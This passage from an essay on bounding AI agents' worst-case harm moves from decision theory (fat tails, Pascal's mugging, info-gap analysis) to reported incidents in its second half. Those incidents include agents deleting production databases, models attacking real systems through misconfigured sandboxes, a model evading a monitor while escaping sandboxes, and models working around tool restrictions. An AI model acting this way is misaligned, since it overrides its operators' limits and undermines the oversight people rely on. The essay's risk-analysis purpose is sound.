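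But if one bad update in 1,000 gets past the cap, the formula gives an infinite average again. Real losses always have some limit, which we can set at $500 trillion, very roughly all the private wealth in the world. With that limit, the updates that get past the cap add only about $13,000 to the $7.9m average at an exponent of 1. At an exponent of 0.5, they raise the average from $62m to $107m.

### The dismal theorem

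Economists have debated this problem mainly in relation to climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that expected values can become infinite even when the underlying risk looks mild.

Suppose the growth of future consumption follows a bell curve, so that extreme falls are very rare. An economist who knew the curve's exact width would get a finite answer. But the economist has to estimate the width from limited observations, and there is always some chance that the true curve is much wider. Averaging over the possible widths gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail, which shrinks about as slowly as a Pareto distribution's.

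The result also depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. In a standard formula, its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when only 1% is left. This value grows faster than the fat tail shrinks, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, and it stays infinite with any finite amount of data. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer.

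Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and didn't recommend following it literally. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. If they value survival at 100 times their yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if they value it at 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. But the answer depends heavily on this minimum, and nobody knows what it should be.

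Weitzman's theorem probably doesn't apply to most agents. He exempts risks that threaten only a small part of what a person or society owns, because the possible loss is naturally limited. That exemption covers the risk of deleting one company's database, but it might not cover the risks from an agent that updates software used worldwide.

### Which assumptions produce the infinity?

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects to letting the value of an extra dollar rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, because zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Pindyck compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C by the end of the century. The chance of more than 10°C is 4.1% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.67% under the thin-tailed one.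 In Pindyck's simple model, warming of 10°C destroys 91% of consumption.

The figures below follow from Pindyck's formulas with η set to 2. They show the expected value of an extra future dollar relative to a dollar today, depending on when the extra dollar's value stops rising.

| Value stops rising when consumption falls to | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
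| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never stops | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely (a 22% chance of warming above 3°C, against 16%). Pindyck is right that a fat tail alone doesn't settle how much to spend. But Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replies that the result may still be sensitive to how the analyst cuts off the tail. The last column supports his point, since moving the limit from 1% of consumption to 0.1% makes the fat-tailed result almost five times as large but leaves the thin-tailed one unchanged.

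Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, also objects to giving a dollar unlimited value. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumptions without a floor would imply that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. In his simplified version, the infinity appears only if η is at least 1 plus the Pareto exponent for falls in consumption. He examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, along with other records of economic disasters, and settled on an exponent of about 3. That would require η to be at least 4, which he considers too high. But his estimates for the very largest falls are about 2.3, which would require an η of only 3.3, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports economists use. The lack of any worldwide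 catastrophe in the records of the kind Weitzman worries about also weakens his evidence.

Nordhaus's most useful point for choosing safeguards is that the theorem doesn't model a choice between actions. Expected harm can be infinite even when the best decision is clear. The refund check and the removal of the permission to delete backups both leave the danger from updates unchanged, so the company can ignore that danger when comparing them. One saves $80,000 a year and the other $50,000. Minimax regret can also use this difference, but minimax loss can't. The company can't use any of this to decide how much to spend on making updates safer.

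Nordhaus's earthquake example suggests a test. A city first decides how far from a fault people may build by considering earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and gets 100 metres. It then repeats the analysis with lower and lower cutoffs, such as 0.1% and 0.01%. If the distance levels off, the city can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and 1,000 metres, the least likely events are determining the decision. The company could test its batch size for updates in the same way. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, so the company would have to repeat the test for each permission.

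### Pascal's mugging

The expected-harm rule can also go wrong when every outcome is finite. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, and finds larger promises even less believable. The mugger then offers to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

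The trick works because the mugger can raise the promise faster than Pascal lowers the probability. A consultant could try the same trick on the invented company by asking for $80,000 to prevent a disaster that the managers consider a one-in-a-trillion chance. If the harm is measured in money, the managers are fairly safe, because the expected harm is at most $500, one trillionth of the $500 trillion limit. But if the consultant counts future lives, there is no obvious limit. A pure worst-case rule makes the managers even easier to exploit, since the consultant only has to get the disaster onto the list.

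They could fairly reply that paying might cause some other enormous disaster, but they would then have to compare two tiny probabilities, neither of which they can estimate.

One response is to cap how bad any outcome can count as. *Comments on Pascal's Mugging*, an online discussion, quotes a mathematical result that, in a formal model of reasoning about every computable possibility, expected utility settles on a finite value only if utility has such a bound. The cap defeats the mugger's argument, but it also makes the largest disasters count as almost equally bad. Suppose a government scores a loss L as L/(L + $1bn), which can never exceed 1. Cutting a loss from $100bn to $10bn then lowers the score by 0.081, while cutting a loss from $1bn to $700m lowers it by 0.088, so the government would rather save $300m than $90bn.

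Pascal could also treat tiny probabilities as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online essay, suggests that such probabilities may violate an assumption behind expected-utility theory, though it concedes that any exact cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The suggestion has some merit, because multiplying by likelihood makes most sense when luck averages out, and a one-in-a-trillion chance won't average out within the life of any company.

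But someone can bring almost any risk below a probability cutoff by splitting it into more specific versions. If the cutoff is one in a million, a disaster with a chance of five in a million counts, but ten versions of it with a chance of one in two million each do not. Stefánsson showed that many ignored risks can also add up to a large one. Weitzman objects to such cutoffs in climate economics, where analysts in effect set small, imprecise probabilities to zero.

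### Who decides which disasters are credible?

Any company that uses the worst-case rule already has a cutoff of this kind, because its list of outcomes would never end if nobody left anything out. Whoever chooses what to leave out is judging likelihood, as the reactor designers did when they left out meteor strikes.

That decision can matter more under the worst-case rule than under the expected-harm rule. Suppose the invented company has not yet granted any permission to install updates, and one of its engineers describes a way for an attacker to use the agent to damage every customer at once. The attack would cost $1bn, and the engineer puts the yearly chance at one in 100,000. Adding it to the list raises expected harm by $10,000 a year and leaves the order of the three safeguards unchanged. Under the worst-case rule, removing the permission to delete backups goes from the best safeguard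 to a worthless one, because the worst case is now $1bn whether or not the company removes that permission.

Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that it needs only a threshold, and that people can agree on a threshold more easily than on a probability. This is often true. The company's two engineers disagree about the yearly chance of deletion, but both think it is above one in 100,000, so with that threshold they agree to list deletion. Pindyck similarly argues that if people face a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" from climate change and can reduce it, they should act without a long debate about the shape of the tail.

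How well this defence works depends on the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose two managers disagree only about whether to list losses with at least a one in 1,000 chance or at least a one in 10,000 chance.

| Distribution of losses | Largest listed loss at 1 in 1,000 | Largest listed loss at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail (exponential, $1m average) | $6.9m | $9.2m |
| Fat tail (Pareto, exponent 1, $1m minimum) | $1bn | $10bn |

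The managers can more or less compromise with the thin tail, but with the fat tail the worst case depends almost entirely on the threshold, so agreeing on a threshold is as hard as agreeing on the worst case itself.

A company could do without a threshold by listing everything the agent's permissions allow, however unlikely. This works well for a fixed payment limit but badly for permission to write and install code, especially if more capable models find uses for it that nobody thought to list.

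The expected-harm rule has the same problem, because analysts using it also choose which scenarios to include. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1 and the $500 trillion limit, the expected harm is about $21m. An analyst who treats every loss above $1bn as a $1bn loss gets $7.9m, less than half of that.

### Info-gap analysis and robust decision making

Info-gap analysis is one method meant to help people choose without assigning probabilities or agreeing on a worst case. Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed it from the 1980s onwards. An analyst starts with a best estimate and the largest loss a company will accept, then works out how wrong the estimate can be before each option would lose more than that. The company picks the option that tolerates the largest error.

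Suppose the company's estimates for leaks and deletions might both be too low by the same factor, k. The expected harm that remains, in thousands of dollars a year, is then 20 + 90k with the refund check and 100 + 40k with the permission removal.

| Most the company will accept | Refund check tolerates k up to | Permission removal tolerates k up to |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 1.1 | Fails even if the estimates are right |
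| $150,000 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| $200,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $500,000 | 5.3 | 10 |

A company with a limit below $164,000 should buy the refund check, and one with a higher limit should remove the permission. The lower limit leaves little room for error, so the company needs the option that does best when its estimates are nearly right.

The same approach works for an uncertain tail. If the company estimates an exponent of 1.5 for bad updates and can accept an average loss of $10m, the true exponent can be as low as 1.11 without a cap before the average exceeds that limit. With the $1bn cap, it can be as low as about 0.93, where the average loss would be infinite without the cap.

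The analyst needs a best estimate, a rule for how errors grow and a limit on losses, but doesn't need to know the largest possible error. Critics, notably the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, argue that this is a worst-case rule applied around an estimate. If the estimate is little better than a guess, a safeguard's tolerance of small errors is very little evidence of how it will perform when the truth is far away. That objection is serious for an agent with no track record, but weaker for refunds, where the company has years of data.

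Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making, which planners have used for problems such as water supply in southern California. Analysts using this method run a computer model thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions and look for what each plan's failures have in common. They then try to design a plan that avoids those failures, and repeat the process.

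The invented company could vary the yearly chance of deletion from 0.01% to 1% and its cost from $5m to $500m. With values spaced evenly on logarithmic scales, the refund check does worse than removing the permission in about 40% of combinations. That 40% isn't a probability, because nobody has said how likely each combination is. It is more useful to know that the refund check does worse whenever the chance times the cost is above $80,000. Anyone could work that out by hand here, but a realistic model might have dozens of uncertain inputs. The managers could then look for a third option, such as removing the permission and adding a cheap daily cap on refunds.

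This method takes much more work than info-gap analysis. The analyst has to build a model, choose a range for every input and define failure, and the analysis will miss any disaster left out of the model. The ranges also reintroduce a worst case, since somebody has to decide that deletion won't cost more than $500m. The company can at least widen the ranges and see whether its choice changes, as in Nordhaus's test.

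### Removing the largest jumps

In the third chapter of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee study a softer worst-case rule. The company imagines an opponent who can make its estimates worse but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The value of a risk is the greatest expected loss that the opponent can produce after subtracting the penalty, which works out as

(1/δ) × ln(average of e^(δL))

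where L is the loss and δ sets how cautious the company is. When δ is close to zero, the penalty is severe and the result is close to expected harm. When δ is large, the result approaches the worst case. For the 0.1% chance of a $50m deletion, with L in millions of dollars, it is:

- $65,000 if δ is 0.01
- $1.4m if δ is 0.1
- $43m if δ is 1

The first of these figures would leave the refund check ahead, and the other two would put the permission removal first.

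Nagaraj and Lee model losses that arrive in sudden jumps on top of a steady drift. They prove that the value is finite only if the probability of very large jumps falls at least exponentially with their size. Even then, too much caution can make it infinite. At the level of caution used in one simulation with exponentially distributed jumps, the opponent makes the average jump 67% larger, and at two and a half times that level the formula has no finite answer.

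Pareto losses fail this condition at every exponent, including 1.5, where the ordinary average is only $3m. Lognormal losses, whose logarithms follow a bell curve and which analysts often use to model the cost of incidents, fail it too. When Nagaraj and Lee simulated lognormal losses with larger and larger samples, their estimates were 13.9, 66.9, 38.0 and 89.9. After they cut off the largest losses, the estimate was stable at 2.72. This version of the worst-case rule therefore fails for some losses that the expected-harm rule can handle, but it works again once the largest possible losses are removed.

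They treat that removal as prevention, as in their theorem about a single agent. The proof assumes that the rate of jumps and the agent's reach stay constant, but they rarely would for an agent that keeps gaining customers and permissions. If these quantities vary, the formula gives only an upper limit on what their opponent can achieve.

The answer still depends on where the company cuts off the losses. With δ at 1, raising the cutoff from $50m to $100m raises the value from $43m to $93m. Weitzman's floor creates a similar problem, but he had to guess how much a civilisation could lose, whereas a company can choose how many systems its agent may update at once. The company then has to make sure the limit holds. In the model, any chance that the limit fails and allows an unlimited lognormal loss makes the value infinite again.

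## How well can the worst case of a current agent be bounded?

The limit of 1,000 systems per update capped the company's possible loss, but only while the limit held. A company can try to bound an agent's worst case by what the agent can do, what it can access, or how much it can do before someone notices.

| Bound | What the company has to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent can't do the harmful task, even with good tools, many attempts and a large budget | A better model, or more effort with the same one |
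| Reach | Every permission, password and connection that the agent has or could get | The agent has more access than anyone thought, or gets more |
| Time to notice | How fast the agent can do harm, and the longest it could go on before someone stops it | One action does all the harm, or nobody notices |

One bound is enough to limit a particular harm, as long as it holds. If an agent really has no way to reach the backups, it can't damage them, however capable it is and however rarely anyone reads its logs.

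### What the agent is able to do

An agent's lack of ability can limit the harm it does without any work by the company. If no model can break into a well-defended network, a customer-service agent can't either, even if its connections would let it try. But this limit can stop holding within months as models improve.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models. Two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

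| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a security company helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems, but gave them no account on the company's network and no human help. Unlike in earlier tests, it hadn't planted a weakness for them to find.

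*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI defender responded to the attack. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

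A company therefore can't use the results to estimate how often such an attack would succeed against its own network. They do show that at least one current model can take over a hardened network unaided. Zorz notes that AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

### Why a failed test is a weak bound

A test run can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, partly because a capable model can fail by chance. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

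An agent can also fail a test because the tester made little effort. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness (the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its work) then closed the gap. A company that had chosen one of the other 17 models because it failed would have been relying on the limits of the first harness. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

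Failure on the hardest tasks also gives little reassurance about untested tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". But GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on the "Easy" (14%) and "Medium" (15%) challenges than on the "Hard" ones, so the labels were a poor guide to what that model would find difficult. A dangerous real task might look like an Elite challenge to a human expert and still be within a model's ability.

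The date of an assessment also matters, because AI capabilities are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks progress by "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined this as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

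At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose a company estimates that a certain attack would take a skilled person 270 hours, and feels safe because its agent's time horizon is only 27 hours. Agents would reach 270 hours in about 12 months. With the doubling time of around seven months that METR had found for 2019 to 2025, they would have taken nearly two years.

Even that is too generous, because a time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and an attacker may need only one success. If the agent had a 10% chance of completing the 270-hour task today, and its attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

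The measurements are also imprecise. When METR (2026) updated its tests in January, the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, a gap equal to more than four months of progress at the current rate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated how long people would take on the rest.

A company could try to forecast an agent's ability instead of waiting for the next test, but recent forecasts have been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyberattacks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that trend too. The earlier estimate implies that time horizons grow slightly less than threefold in a year, and the later one implies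 nearly sixfold.

When a test fails to elicit harmful behavior from an agent, the result bounds the agent's worst case only for that test, at that level of effort, on that date. This limit is also a problem for developers' capability thresholds.

### What the agent can reach

A company can bound an agent's reach by reading the agent's permissions and checking that the controls block everything else. This doesn't require forecasting what models will be able to do. Four deletions in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this method works fairly well for ordinary mistakes.

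| Incident | Permission held | Harm | Reversed? | Foreseeable from the permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | Could change the live database, despite an instruction to freeze all changes | Lost records on more than 1,200 executives | Yes, by the user | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Could remove the platform's cloud systems | Lost the production database | Yes, by the cloud provider within 24 hours | Yes |
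| PocketOS | Held a token meant for a limited function but with broad permissions | Lost production data and backups, with a 30-hour outage | Accounts differ, though the cloud provider helped | Only from the token's real permissions |
| A TV show's edit | Reportedly had access to the production server | Months of work on a finished season | No | Yes |

In three of these cases, anyone who read the permissions could have seen that the agent could delete the data, but not how likely it was to do so. None of the deletions required unusual ability. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, blamed himself for relying too much on the agent, which had been free to act on the live systems.

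Someone who read the agents' permissions would have predicted the final harm less well. Jason Lemkin, the investor whose database Replit's agent deleted, recovered the data through a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. The TV production did not recover what it had lost. A worst-case estimate should still assume that recovery will fail, because overestimating the harm is the safer error.

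AI developers have also given agents more access than they intended, as PocketOS did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security tests in which Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access. Claude was told this, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Someone estimating the worst case from the test's description alone would have concluded that the agent could do no more than fail the test.

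In AISI's own incident, by contrast, the agents had internet access by design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI granted it because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real people and systems outside their task. This possibility was evident from the agents' permissions. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and before resuming them, it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests.

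Sandbox boundaries seem to have been more reliable than their configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a search of the company's recent internal tests of unreleased models. Where the tests used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of anything outside. A company that wants to bound an agent's worst case by limiting what it can reach should therefore also try forbidden actions itself, because a list of intended permissions would have missed the problem both at PocketOS and in Anthropic's tests.

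### How much happens before anyone notices

If a harm consists of many small actions, the company can bound it by how quickly someone would step in:

greatest loss = largest loss per action × most actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose the invented company limits its agent to refunds of $500 and to ten refunds a minute. If somebody would stop a run of bad refunds within an hour, the company can lose at most $300,000. If nobody checks between Friday evening and Monday morning, 60 hours later, it can lose $18m, nine times the cost of the data leak. Cutting the limit to one refund a minute reduces that to $1.8m.

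Alerts don't help when a single action does all the damage. The agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds, so even an alert after ten would have come too late.

The company also needs to know the maximum length of a harmful run, rather than the usual length. This is hard to establish because the longest runs are the ones nobody has found yet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from October. In tests and internal work, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

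Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the attacks it had reported over the summer. But it describes them as the cases identified "to date", and while it is still finding old incidents, it can't set an upper limit on how long one might go unnoticed.

According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where the model can't finish a task as instructed and works around the restriction instead of stopping. The summary adds that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked their security and monitoring. This limited what the models could reach while Anthropic was unsure how well it could notice such actions.

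Monitoring agents may also get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses monitors, often AI models themselves, that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

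*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning therefore sees less of what such a model is doing. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

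In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. An estimate of expected harm might start from the 16%, but the 45% is more relevant to the worst case, because an attacker would look for a way around the refusals.

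The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI considers monitoring useful. Stronger sandboxes may therefore help monitors as well as contain the agent, because they make escapes more complicated. Monitoring can also prevent harm. The classifier that Anthropic has added to its tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company therefore learns almost immediately of any action the classifier recognises, but still has to search transcripts for those it misses.

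Newer models may also cause fewer incidents. Anthropic recreated one of its summer incidents in a simulation and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Claude Mythos 5, though still at rates it calls concerning. In every case they first stated that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in a real one. If the improvement is real, it reduces expected harm but not the worst case, since the models still sometimes take the same harmful actions.

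Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection hasn't kept pace with capability and that nobody can contain what they can't see. The first claim fits AISI's results. The second is too strong, because a payment limit that a bank enforces will contain an agent even when nobody is watching it. But somebody has to check that the limit is still in place.

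### When the agent can widen its own access

As models improve, an agent's lack of ability limits the worst case less. Better models can also reduce the time people have to notice a problem, because they work faster and leave less for a monitor to read. Limits on what the agent can access are more reliable, because even a very capable agent can't use a permission it doesn't have. They weaken if the agent can obtain that permission.

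Suppose the invented company has removed its agent's permission to delete backups. The agent can still read a settings file containing an old administrator token, which it could use to change anyone's permissions, including its own. The worst case is therefore still the $50m deletion, though the company thinks it is the $2m leak. To find the real limit, the company has to list what the agent can do now, add any access the agent could gain by doing those things, and repeat until the list stops growing. In this example, the company could fix the problem by cancelling the token.

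This search finds only the access that the company's own settings allow. An agent might also break into other systems if it is able enough. In the Zero Energy test, the models started with no account on the network and gained administrative control of the research systems. A list of their initial permissions would have contained almost nothing worrying. A limit on reach that depends on the agent being unable to defeat a security control is partly a limit on ability, and it can stop holding just as quickly as other limits on ability.

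The Zero Energy models were told to break in. An agent can also widen its access during ordinary work, as Claude did when it got around the limits on its own tool, but this seems to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's responses. A company whose agents produce a million responses a year could still see up to 100 attempts. The rate doesn't necessarily fall with each release. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

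The limits most likely to last are those that would hold even if the agent took over every system it is connected to. If a company pays refunds from a prepaid account with $20,000 in it and no credit, the agent can't pay out more than $20,000 until someone adds money. A $20,000 spending limit in software that the agent helps to maintain gives much less protection. A copy of the company's data on a disconnected drive would survive even if the agent made itself administrator of the whole network, unless it persuaded somebody to plug the drive in.

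There is no equivalent for the data leak, because the agent needs customer records to do its job, and a copy on a drive doesn't stop anyone from reading the original. But the company can keep fewer records. If the cost of a leak is proportional to the number of records, and nine in ten belong to customers who left years ago, permanently deleting those would cut the maximum cost from $2m to $200,000, however capable the next model is.
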